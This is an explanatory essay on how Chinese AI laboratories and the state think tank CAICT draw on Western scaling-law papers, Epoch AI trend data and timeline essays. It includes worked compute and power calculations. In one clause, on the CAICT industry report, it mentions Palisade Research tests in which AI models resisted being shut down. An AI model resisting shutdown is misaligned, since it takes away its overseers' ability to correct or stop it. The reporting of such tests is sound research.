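# How Chinese AI developers and policymakers use Western AI trend research and timeline essays

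## What Western forecasters publish, who in China reads it, and what counts as use

Companies build the leading AI systems of the 2020s by training very large models on text and other data, and the scale of this training has grown several-fold every year. Researchers measure it in compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, used to train or run a model. More compute has so far produced better models, so a small community of mostly American and British researchers tries to forecast AI progress from the growth of its inputs. Some of them expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within a few years, and superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task, not long after.

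Nearly all of this work is published in English and is free on the open web. China has the laboratories that follow the American leaders most closely, and many of its engineers, officials and journalists read new forecasts on the day they come out. It is much harder to establish whether these readers learn anything new from the forecasts, and Western writers disagree about it.

### Trend series, scaling studies and timeline essays

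A trend series is a set of measurements over time, often extrapolated into the future. The leading publisher is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a free database of machine-learning models from 1950 onwards. The latest count, in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, is more than 3,700 models. Epoch's best-known finding is that the training compute of the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over four years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 625, but the interval gives a range from 256 to almost 1,300. Epoch also estimates how much compute five named developers use, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a reader at another AI company can find estimates for competitors.

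Scaling studies measure how model performance changes with compute. Experimenters train a family of models of different sizes, record the error of each, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts the error of a larger model before anyone trains it. Researchers at OpenAI published the best-known early example, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in 2020. Readers mainly take away a method. Any laboratory with enough chips can repeat the experiment on its own data and get a formula that describes its own models better than the published one does.

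A timeline essay argues for a date by which advanced AI will arrive. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is a scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) groups it with three other American essays that predict superintelligent AI within the next few years. Such essays usually take their numbers from other people's trend research and add a sequence of events, a set of reasons, and a view of what governments will or should do. Some publications fall between trend research and timeline essays. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, for example, extends trends in compute, investment, data and electricity to the end of the decade, explicitly assuming that compute drives progress.

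### Who reads it in China

Six companies make most of the Chinese models known abroad. The trading firm High-Flyer backs DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, whose R1 model shocked investors worldwide in early 2025. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, and MiniMax are independent startups. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, report that Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue from running models on its clients' own machines, while MiniMax earned 73% from abroad. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, are large platform companies with their own research teams.

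Researchers at these firms read English without help. In spring 2026 a group of American and British writers toured most of the leading laboratories. Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) describes researchers in their mid-twenties who took their degrees in China, had mostly never studied abroad, spent their days on X and could discuss their work in English with little trouble. Nathan Lambert, an American model builder who was also on the tour, recalls in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* a researcher who quoted the writer Dan Wang's thesis that engineers run China and lawyers run the United States, so at least some of their reading goes beyond technical papers. But Lambert also found that far fewer Chinese than American researchers had opinions about the long-term social risks of their models, so they may not read timeline essays as eagerly as they read papers.

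In *Topology of "China AI"*, Afra Wang (2025) interviews an engineer, identified as H, at one of China's largest technology companies. H starts his day on X and debates on LessWrong, the forum where much of the Western argument about AI timelines takes place. He deleted Zhihu, the Chinese question-and-answer site, because he found only recycled material there. His habits may not be typical, since he is a single case and Wang sought him out because he moves easily between the Chinese and Western AI communities.

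The ties are even closer among the firms' leaders. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh (Fortune, 2026). Osawa and Victor report in *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies* that ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui to help lead its AI research. Wu had spent 17 years at Google and was a key researcher on its Gemini models. Someone with that career knows firsthand much about Google that Epoch has to estimate from outside.

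AI research flows mostly from the West to China. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, observed that most Chinese researchers can read English and that nearly all major Western research is immediately translated into Chinese. He said the reverse was not true. His comments appear in a list reprinted in The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019). They are seven years old, but everything the 2026 travellers reported is consistent with them.

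The state body that comes up most often in this field is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that also sets standards and certifies products. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, China's monitoring of foreign technology through open sources rests on statutes that go back to 1958, employs some 100,000 people and informs national decisions. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) also describes science diplomats who watch for technological breakthroughs from embassies and consulates in 52 countries. English is no obstacle for the state as an organisation, but senior ministers and party officials probably encounter foreign forecasts in digests, or through the companies and academics whom ministries consult.

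Everyone else depends on translation, which the technology media provide. The most important outlets are AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), which each have millions of followers on the messaging platform WeChat. Their staff work quickly and directly from English sources. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026, AI Era published a summary the next day.

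### Four levels of uptake, and the test of new information

"China uses Western forecasts" can mean at least four different things. Suppose Epoch publishes a figure on training compute. If an engineer in Beijing reads it, that is exposure. If a think tank prints it in a report and credits Epoch, that is citation. It counts as use only when a planner puts the figure into a calculation of how many chips the firm will need. If the firm then orders more chips than it otherwise would have, the figure has changed a decision. These levels do not have to come in order. A planner can use a number without crediting it, and an author can cite a number that plays no part in the argument.

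What a reader learned from a publication is a separate question from what the reader did with it. Information counts as new if the reader got it from the publication and could not already get it from open papers, products on the market or the reader's own staff. This depends on the reader, so a curve that a Moonshot engineer already knows may be new to a provincial official.

A single estimate from a publication can pass the test for use, as a hypothetical example shows. A Chinese laboratory has fitted a scaling curve to a series of its own models, and on that curve every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by a fifth. Its largest training run so far took 10²⁵ FLOP. Its engineers read a public estimate that an American rival used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its latest model, thirty times as much, with an uncertainty range of ten to a hundred times. From their curve, they calculate that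 thirty times the compute should lower the error by about 28%, with a range of 20% to 36%.

The engineers already knew how much additional compute helps. They could also test the rival's product against their own, so they knew roughly how far behind they were. The only new information is the rival's compute, which helps explain the gap. If the rival's lead is about what thirty times the compute would produce, the laboratory needs chips. If the lead is much larger, the rival has techniques that the laboratory lacks, and chips alone will not close the gap. The range is so wide that the engineers may not be able to tell which is true. They have reached the level of use, and might change their plans, without leaving any trace that an outsider could find.

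Something close to this happened on the 2026 tour, when the visitors told researchers at one laboratory roughly how many GPUs, the chips used for training, OpenAI has per researcher. The hosts' "jaws literally dropped", according to Interconnected, even though they understood compute very well. Some Chinese laboratories ration it so tightly that they give three chips to research for every one on pre-training (the main training run) and one on post-training (the refinement that follows). The account omits the GPU figure and the laboratory's name because the writer blended private conversations into composites, and it does not report whether anyone changed plans afterwards.

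### What the public record can show

Exposure and citation are easy to document, but use is much harder, and changed decisions can hardly be documented at all, because the internal reports of Chinese government bodies and the planning memos of companies don't reach the public. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. Wu and colleagues, for example, used more than 1,600 job advertisements to infer what six Chinese firms were planning. They could tell that ByteDance still runs models on Nvidia chips and is also looking at Chinese ones. They could not tell how far any firm had come in replacing Nvidia, because they lacked figures on how much compute each firm has and how it uses it.

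A citation doesn't prove that a source influenced a policy. An official may have settled on the policy first, then added a figure from a foreign source because foreign figures look authoritative.

A lack of public discussion of Western forecasts is also hard to interpret. People in China censor themselves and use coded language on sensitive subjects, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes, and American essays that cast China as the adversary are sensitive. H told Wang that DeepSeek needs approval from the Hangzhou party committee's propaganda department for its external communications, though this claim rests on his word. A clearer example comes from the media, where one Chinese financial news service published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, which someone must have read in order to cut it.

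Interviews are useful evidence but not fully reliable. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the 2026 tour, warns that the people the group met were doing their best to make a good impression.

### Do the forecasts alert China, or repeat what it knows?

Those who think Western forecasts alert China can argue that many Chinese engineers know about scaling but few are convinced of where it leads. Wang and H agreed that few people in China seriously expect superintelligence, and H could name only one founder, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, as truly committed to AGI. An official who regards AI as one promising industry among several would have reason to spend far more if an American essay persuaded him that AI will settle the balance of power. One possible channel is the commentators around AI Era and Synced, who, according to AI Frontiers, may have significant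 influence on policymakers and on staff at the leading laboratories, though the article gives no example of a decision that changed.

The opposing view is that the forecasts contain little that Chinese engineers don't already know. Lambert describes the laboratories as ideal fast followers, quick to absorb the literature and good at problems that somebody elsewhere has shown to be solvable. They also believe firmly in scaling. The Wire China's *The Moonshot Moment* (2026) reports that at Moonshot's party for its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, a large screen flashed "K3 Scale Up!" and a ruder version for K4. According to Lingua Sinica, an anonymous source whom the 2026 travellers had met told *The Beijing News* that, apart from top American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the Chinese side was ahead of the visiting scholars in practical experience. That claim is partly bravado, but the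 exception matters because Chinese engineers lack first-hand knowledge of the closed American companies, whose compute Epoch tries to estimate.

Forecasters have had the same argument among themselves. In the comments on *Announcing Epoch* (2022), by Sevilla, Besiroglu, Heim and colleagues, one reader worried that such work would get more people excited about scaling up. Someone replied that talk of scaling was unlikely to make major companies invest much more, since they already had huge incentives to do so. It also emerged that Epoch had dropped a project or cut information at least three times to avoid drawing attention to a topic. The reply about incentives concerned big companies in general, and it is much less convincing for a ministry, which has no product to sell and may not already see a reason to invest in scaling.

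Both views can be right about different people, so the test of new information has to be applied to each reader separately. The most useful evidence is timing. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, took many in China by surprise, although OpenAI's scaling results had been public for more than two years. The product alerted those people when open papers had not. To credit a forecast with a Chinese decision, one would want the decision to come after the forecast and before any product that could have prompted it anyway. That has been harder to show since ChatGPT, because striking products have arrived every few months.

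## Scaling-law papers and Chinese laboratories' own experiments

The influence of scaling studies is easier to trace in China than that of any other Western research on AI progress, because laboratories that repeat the experiments usually publish their own results. Learning has also gone both ways, since a Chinese company measured scaling in language models two years before OpenAI did.

### What a scaling law states

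A language model is a neural network with a very large number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It learns by predicting each next token, a word or piece of a word, in its training text. Its loss measures how wrong these predictions are, so lower is better. A scaling law gives the loss as a function of the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D.

Compute ties N and D together. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct itself. So the training compute C, in FLOP, is roughly

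C ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

A laboratory usually knows its training compute C in advance, from the number of chips it has and the weeks it can spare, and has to decide whether to use it on a bigger model or on more text. To find the best split, researchers fit two power laws, in which the best model size N grows as C^a and the best amount of text D grows as C^b. The exponents add up to 1 because N times D must equal C/6.

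*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020) estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of training text as compute to the power 0.27. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text, which should cut its loss by about 11%. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data."

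Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, disagreed two years later in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, and three analyses gave values of a between 0.46 and 0.50. Model and data should therefore grow about equally, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They traced the disagreement partly to OpenAI's training schedule. Training gradually lowers the learning rate, the size of each correction, until the end of a run. The OpenAI team gave all its models the same long schedule and treated the loss partway through as the loss of a shorter run. But a run planned to be short would have finished with small corrections and a lower loss. Many of OpenAI's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best split shifts as models grow.

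DeepMind then tested its result at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

### Baidu's measurement of 2017

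Researchers at the search company Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory published a study of scaling in December 2017. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) covered translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The researchers cut each training set into portions that roughly doubled in size, searched for the best model for each portion, and plotted the error against the amount of data. The runs took about fifty years of GPU time.

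In Baidu's word-level language models, the loss fell as D^−0.0656, and two different network designs gave almost the same exponent. Ten times as much text lowered the loss by 14%, so halving it would take almost 40,000 times as much. The size of the best model grew as D^0.69. With C ≈ 6ND, this gives a ≈ 0.41 and b ≈ 0.59, closer to DeepMind's result than to OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because Baidu looked for the best model for a given data set, regardless of compute, and used older recurrent networks, while OpenAI and DeepMind used Transformers.

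Kaplan and colleagues called the Baidu work perhaps the closest to their own. They noted that Baidu found that data had to grow faster than model size, whereas they found it could grow more slowly. Dario Amodei, one of Kaplan's co-authors, was first author of the earlier Baidu speech-recognition paper whose model the Hestness team reused.

The basic finding, that error falls along a predictable curve as data and models grow, was published under a Chinese company's name two years before OpenAI's paper. The Baidu team also argued in print for continued growth in compute. But OpenAI went on to build GPT-3, so knowing about the curve was evidently not enough to make a company spend money on scaling.

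### The giant models of 2021

Huawei's answer to GPT-3 came in April 2021. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) wrote that they built the model because OpenAI allowed only limited access to GPT-3 and had trained it mainly on English. They filtered about 80 terabytes of raw data down to 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text and trained the model on 2,048 of Huawei's own Ascend 910 chips.

The Huawei team also ran a small scaling experiment, in which models of 2.6 billion, 13 billion and 207 billion parameters reached training losses of 2.64, 2.58 and 2.49. Increasing the parameter count eightyfold lowered the loss by about 6%, whereas under OpenAI's scaling law for fully trained models the reduction would be 28%. The reduction was smaller because the runs stopped while the losses were still falling, and the team itself called the models under-trained.

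It is unclear how much compute Huawei used to train the largest PanGu-α model. The training schedule in the PanGu-α paper implies about 410 billion tokens, or 5 × 10²³ FLOP. But *Yuan 1.0* (2021), which describes a rival 245-billion-parameter model from the server maker Inspur, puts the figure at 796 petaflop-days, or 7 × 10²² FLOP. OpenAI's coefficients give a best size of about 440 billion parameters for the higher compute figure and about 100 billion for the lower one. PanGu-α has 200 billion, so Huawei probably did not calculate its size from the OpenAI paper. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters seem a likelier target.

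The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, went much further with Wu Dao 2.0. *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023) records 1.75 trillion parameters, 4.9 terabytes of images and text, and the claim that the model was the biggest in the world. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), the press described it as ten times the size of GPT-3 and about a tenth larger than Google's Switch Transformer. However, Switch Transformer sends each token through only a small part of its network, so it needs far less compute than its parameter count suggests. A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much its developer spent on training it or how good it is.

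### After Chinchilla

Two years later Chinese laboratories were training much smaller models on much more text. Huawei's next paper in the series, *PanGu-Σ* (2023), cites the OpenAI and DeepMind studies and a third on models that route tokens as Switch Transformer does. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) lists token counts for several of the new models, which had more training tokens per parameter than the earlier ones.

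| Model | Year | Parameters (billion) | Training tokens (billion) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| PanGu-α (Huawei) | 2021 | 207 | 43 to 410 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Yuan 1.0 (Inspur) | 2021 | 245 | about 180 | 0.7 |
| GLM-130B (Tsinghua and Zhipu) | 2022 | 130 | 400 | 3 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 2022 | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | 2023 | 13 | 2,600 | 200 |
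| DeepSeek LLM (DeepSeek) | 2024 | 67 | 2,000 | 30 |

The token counts for Yuan 1.0 and the lower one for PanGu-α follow from the compute figures in the *Yuan 1.0* paper.

DeepMind's paper probably deserves much of the credit, but Chinese engineers could also copy Llama-1, which Meta released in February 2023. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and anyone who studied it could see that a fairly small model trained on plenty of text worked well. DeepMind's paper also doesn't explain why Baichuan 2 used 200 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company with many users saves money by running a smaller model, so it will deliberately train that model on more tokens than this ratio suggests.

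### DeepSeek's refit, and one budget divided three ways

DeepSeek repeated the experiment. Its first major paper on language models, *DeepSeek LLM: Scaling Open-Source Language Models with Longtermism*, came out in January 2024. It follows DeepMind's second method, in which researchers fix a compute budget, train models of different sizes on it and look for the lowest loss. The team used eight budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and about ten splits between model and data at each. Beforehand it fitted formulas for the best batch size and learning rate at every budget, so that poor settings would not distort the comparison. It also replaced the parameter count with M, the number of operations that the model spends on each token. The fits were

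M = 0.1715 × C^0.5243

D = 5.8316 × C^0.4757

DeepSeek's exponent for model size, 0.52, is close to the 0.49 that DeepMind found with the same method and well below OpenAI's 0.73. It also varied with the training text, from roughly 0.45 to 0.58. DeepSeek concluded from its own runs that the better the text, the more of any additional compute should go into a larger model, a finding that was not in the Western papers. DeepMind had repeated its analysis on two other data sets, obtained 0.50 and 0.53, and taken this as a sign that the choice of data did not matter.

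To see the practical difference, suppose a laboratory has 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train its largest model of that period.

OpenAI's formula takes compute in petaflop-days and uses half of the real budget, here 5,787 petaflop-days, because it assumes a batch size twice the theoretical minimum. The best model has 1.3 × 10⁹ × 5,787^0.73 parameters, or about 725 billion, and dividing C by 6N gives 230 billion training tokens. With DeepMind's 20 tokens per parameter, C equals 120 × N², so N is about 91 billion and D about 1.8 trillion. DeepSeek's fit gives 6.6 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Dividing by six gives about 109 billion parameters, trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

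DeepMind also published a formula for the loss itself:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of natural text, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow.

| Source of coefficients | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss by DeepMind's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 725 billion | 0.23 trillion | 0.3 | 2.00 |
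| DeepMind, 2022 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | 109 billion | 1.5 trillion | 14 | 1.92 |

The small reduction in loss from 2.00 to 1.92 takes a lot of compute. According to the same formula, a laboratory that used DeepMind's split could reach 2.00 with about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a seventh of the budget. A laboratory that followed the OpenAI coefficients exactly would therefore have wasted most of its machine time.

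That estimate is an upper bound on the value of DeepMind's paper to a Chinese reader, because it extrapolates DeepMind's formula far beyond the sizes of the models used to fit it. Kaplan and colleagues also expected their laws to break down somewhere around 10⁴ petaflop-days, which is close to the compute in the example. The direction of the difference is not in doubt, though. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the OpenAI coefficients give 4.7 billion parameters and DeepMind's give 2.9 billion. DeepMind trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one performed better.

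DeepSeek's refit changed the recommended model size by a fifth and the predicted loss by less than 0.01. It mainly gave DeepSeek a scaling curve for its own text and confidence in its settings before an expensive run. After that, its engineers could learn very little about their own models from published scaling laws.

### A trend study made in China

Chinese researchers have also produced trend research of the kind that Epoch AI publishes. In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao, Cai and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ModelBest, a startup that makes the small MiniCPM models, set out to measure how much capability developers get from each parameter.

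To measure a model's density, the researchers trained a family of reference models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to them. They used a second curve, which converts loss into benchmark scores, to work out how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model's score. They call this the model's effective size, and density is the effective size divided by the actual size. A model with 2 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3.

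The team applied the measure to 29 openly released models on five benchmarks. Llama-1 had a density below 0.1 in February 2023, and by 2024 the best models had reached about 3. The highest density doubled roughly every 95 days. The team concluded that companies should compete on density, because a developer who simply builds a bigger model will soon face a smaller one that performs as well and costs less to run.

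One of the paper's calculations uses a Western estimate, by Hobbhahn and others writing for Epoch AI, that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Xiao and colleagues combined it with their own trend to estimate that the effective size of the largest model that fits on a chip of a given price doubles every 88 days. The Western estimate made little difference to the result, which would have been about 100 days without it.

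The law warrants caution because ModelBest has a commercial interest in the idea that small models are the future, one of its own models is among the densest, and the reference models were trained on ModelBest's training text. The authors also concede that some developers tune their models to the benchmarks, which inflates the scores.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) later found a limit to this trend by measuring how many facts 100 openly released models could recall. If density doubled every three and a half months for facts too, accuracy at a fixed model size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The actual increase was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Density had improved on reasoning benchmarks, but a model still needs more parameters to recall more facts.

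### The compute shortfall, and what forecasters could add

That limit matters to laboratories that are short of chips, and DeepSeek had already run into it. In its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and attributed the gap to less training compute. A shortage of chips can push a laboratory towards efficiency, but DeepSeek still planned to close the gap with a larger pre-training run. It saw the need for more scale by comparing its model with commercially available ones, without needing a foreign forecast.

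Chinese laboratories learned a good deal from Western research papers. They took a method from OpenAI's and a correction to it from DeepMind's. The correction may have been as useful as having several times as much compute. They then ran their own experiments on training settings, the effect of data quality and the density of small models. Trend commentary hardly appears in this record, and the only figure from it, on chip prices, could also have been found in a price list.

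In 2022, Chinese laboratories could calculate the approximate training compute of rival Western models from published figures, because DeepMind's paper listed the parameters and training tokens of GPT-3, Gopher and three others. OpenAI published no such figures for GPT-4 in 2023, and laboratories have had to rely on outside estimates since then.

Chinese laboratories can do part of the work of estimating a closed model's training compute themselves. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates the size of closed models from their answers to factual questions, because factual recall rises regularly with size, by about 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. A Chinese team with access to an American model could run the same test. The method is imprecise, and it estimates only the parameter count, N. Calculating compute with the formula C ≈ 6ND also requires D, the number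 of training tokens.

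## Epoch AI's compute and data figures in Chinese official research

Think tanks that advise ministries cannot test scaling laws on their own machines as Chinese laboratories can, so they depend more on figures that others publish. This makes CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, a likely place for Western trend research to reach Chinese officials. Epoch's name appears in CAICT's latest yearly survey of the AI industry.

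CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* ("Research report on the development of the AI industry", 2026) covers topics from model architecture to farm machinery and diplomacy. CAICT credits Epoch under four of the report's 22 figures. The report uses other Western sources just as freely, such as Morgan Stanley for cloud companies' spending and Palisade Research, an American safety group, for tests in which models resisted being shut down.

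### Power at the largest clusters

The most important of the four figures shows how much electricity the world's largest AI clusters need. A cluster is a large group of AI chips connected to work on one task. CAICT describes American projects that are expanding clusters from a hundred thousand chips towards a million, and warns that energy is becoming the main limit on their size. By its own calculation, the power needs of the top clusters may grow about 4.2-fold a year over the next three years (90% interval 3.1 to 5.3), compared with twofold a year since 2019.

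The twofold rate almost certainly comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). CAICT credits only "Epoch AI", but three of the paper's four authors were affiliated with Epoch, and the paper reports the same growth in the same quantity from the same starting year.

Pilz's team compiled a list of 501 AI systems from 2019 to early 2025, using company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and web searches. It included only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. To measure growth, the team fitted a line through the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they first ran. If an owner had not published a system's power requirement, the team estimated it from the number and type of chips, plus an allowance for networking and cooling.

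The fitted growth in power requirements was 2.0 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.2. In January 2019, Summit, an American government machine, had the highest power requirement of the top systems, at 13 megawatts (MW). In March 2025, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, had the highest, at about 300 MW, as much as 250,000 American households use. Growth from Summit to Colossus works out to about 1.7 times a year. The fitted rate is higher because it uses all 57 systems.

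The 4.2 figure is CAICT's own, and it leads to a very different forecast. CAICT's text gives no starting point, so the table below starts from Colossus's 300 MW.

| Growth per year | After one year | After two years | After three years | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (trend since 2019) | 0.6 GW | 1.2 GW | 2.4 GW | 8-fold |
| 3.1 (CAICT, low end) | 0.9 GW | 2.9 GW | 8.9 GW | 30-fold |
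| 4.2 (CAICT, central) | 1.3 GW | 5.3 GW | 22 GW | 74-fold |
| 5.3 (CAICT, high end) | 1.6 GW | 8.4 GW | 45 GW | 149-fold |

One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Pilz and colleagues extended the old trend to June 2030 and got 9 GW for the leading system, which they described as beyond any existing industrial facility. At CAICT's central rate, the largest cluster would pass 9 GW in 2027 or 2028. A later and larger starting point gives even higher numbers.

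CAICT doesn't explain how it reached 4.2. It may have fitted a line to clusters that companies were planning or building, which Epoch AI lists in a table with their expected power. A version of the table with announcements up to about mid-2025 included about 1.6 GW for the second phase of xAI's Colossus 2 in 2026, 2.2 GW for an OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, in 2027, and 3 GW for a South Korean project in 2028. Colossus 2 would then have about five times the power of Colossus little more than a year later, in line with CAICT's forecast. But 3 GW in 2028 would be only ten times the power of Colossus, or growth of about 2.2 times a year. The list probably understates 2028 because few companies announce projects three years ahead, but it would have to be too low by a factor of seven for 22 GW to be right.

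So far the lower rate looks more accurate. Colossus 2 began running in January 2026, and in September Epoch ranked it as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 MW. That is a little over three times the power of Colossus eighteen months earlier, or growth of just over twofold a year. More than two of CAICT's three years remain, and one very large site could change this assessment.

CAICT's forecast also implies that computing speed will grow much faster than it has so far. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while computing per watt improved by a factor of 1.34. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate, using 4.2 times as much power each year would multiply speed by about 5.6 a year.

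CAICT uses the forecast to argue that the race for compute is moving to a "second battlefield", where countries compete to plan electricity and computing together. It adds Musk's prediction that the United States will run short of generating capacity in mid or late 2026. This is both citation and modest use, because a Western trend serves as the baseline for a Chinese forecast.

The twofold trend also counts as new information, though only narrowly. Musk's announcements about Colossus were already available in Beijing, but according to Pilz and colleagues, there was no comprehensive public dataset of AI supercomputers before theirs. The Top500 list depends on voluntary submissions, and commercial databases are closed to the public. Epoch saved CAICT the work of finding and dating hundreds of systems.

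### One credit too many and one missing

Another of the four figures shows how well Chinese cloud platforms ran DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025, which is unrelated to Epoch's work. Across eleven platforms, the share of successful requests rose from 87.01% in February to 99.36% in September, and the average wait for the first token fell from 3.07 seconds to 1.02. In the text, CAICT describes these as its own monitoring data, but the line under the chart credits both CAICT and Epoch AI, probably because someone copied it from the power chart.

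Two months earlier, by contrast, CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a paper on the data centres that supply AI computing, gave compute figures without naming a source for them. It puts the compute needed to train leading models at around 10²⁵ FLOP, growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. Pilz and colleagues give the same growth rate for the most notable models since 2010, and Epoch is the best-known publisher of such estimates, so the growth figure very likely came from Epoch, perhaps at second hand.

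This uncredited figure may be a better example of use than the credited ones, because it supports advice about what to build. CAICT tells local governments and state companies that training a large base model takes a cluster of ten thousand high-end chips, while smaller centres of about 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations a second) are enough for adapting and running existing models.

The arithmetic supports this. Ten thousand chips of the kind in Colossus can in theory perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second. CAICT reports that clusters rarely achieve more than 40 to 50% of their theoretical speed. At 40%, a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would take these chips about 29 days, and a 100-petaflop centre almost eight years. If the compute needed for a leading model grows 4.1 times a year, the ten thousand chips would need about four months to train one a year later, and sixteen months the year after that.

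A Chinese planner needs the growth rate only for the last step of the argument. The current size of training runs is enough to show that small centres can't train large models, and CAICT could have got that figure from any large Chinese laboratory.

### What CAICT already counted

China had official measurements of its computing power before Epoch launched in 2022. In 2021 CAICT published an index that put the country's total in 2020 at 135 exaflops, or 135 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A different CAICT index, published in 2025, gives 788 exaflops of AI computing at the end of June 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. Comparing the two figures doesn't measure growth, because they come from separate series and the first includes ordinary computing.

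In the Western dataset, Pilz and colleagues found about 190 exaflops in China as of March 2025, a quarter of what CAICT counted three months later. They estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a country's true total was probably five to ten times what they had found. For China that would be 950 to 1,900 exaflops, more than CAICT's count. Either the dataset covers China better than the rest of the world, or CAICT misses part of the capacity. The definitions also differ, since Pilz's team left out small systems.

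Chinese officials therefore have little reason to consult Epoch about their own country, but they could learn more from it about the United States. CAICT counts 788 exaflops in all of China, about four times the computing speed of Colossus alone. Pilz and colleagues also estimated that the United States hosts about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset and China about 15%. They were unsure whether China's apparent 40% share at the start of 2022 was real or a result of patchy data.

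CAICT leaves this comparison out of its January survey. It may have considered a foreign estimate of Chinese computing less reliable than its own, or found the comparison too awkward to publish. The survey does report a similar gap in AI investment, which was $38.1 billion in the United States and $3.67 billion in China in the first half of 2025.

In its paper on data centres, CAICT was most concerned that some Chinese centres are busy and others are not. It worried mainly about those that local governments and state-owned investors built, and wanted their owners to work out who would use the machines before building more. Growth rates for the largest American clusters don't help owners do this, and could do harm if a city took them as a reason to build another centre.

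The timing also makes it unlikely that Epoch prompted the construction. CAICT dates national support for AI computing centres to 2020, when the planning commission included them in its "new infrastructure" programme. That was two years before Epoch existed. A plan for data centres covering 2021 to 2023 followed.

### CAICT's changing view of scaling

CAICT uses Epoch's data but does not share the premise behind much of Epoch's forecasting, that more compute will keep producing much better models. CAICT has moved further from that premise over the past two years.

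In December 2024, CAICT's *人工智能发展报告（2024年）*, an earlier general report on AI, stated in its foreword that the scaling law "still works". It named OpenAI as a source of the law and said the industry used the law to decide how much to invest in compute, parameters and data. It was more cautious about the future, noting that returns from pre-training were diminishing and that developers might therefore put more of their compute into post-training and running models.

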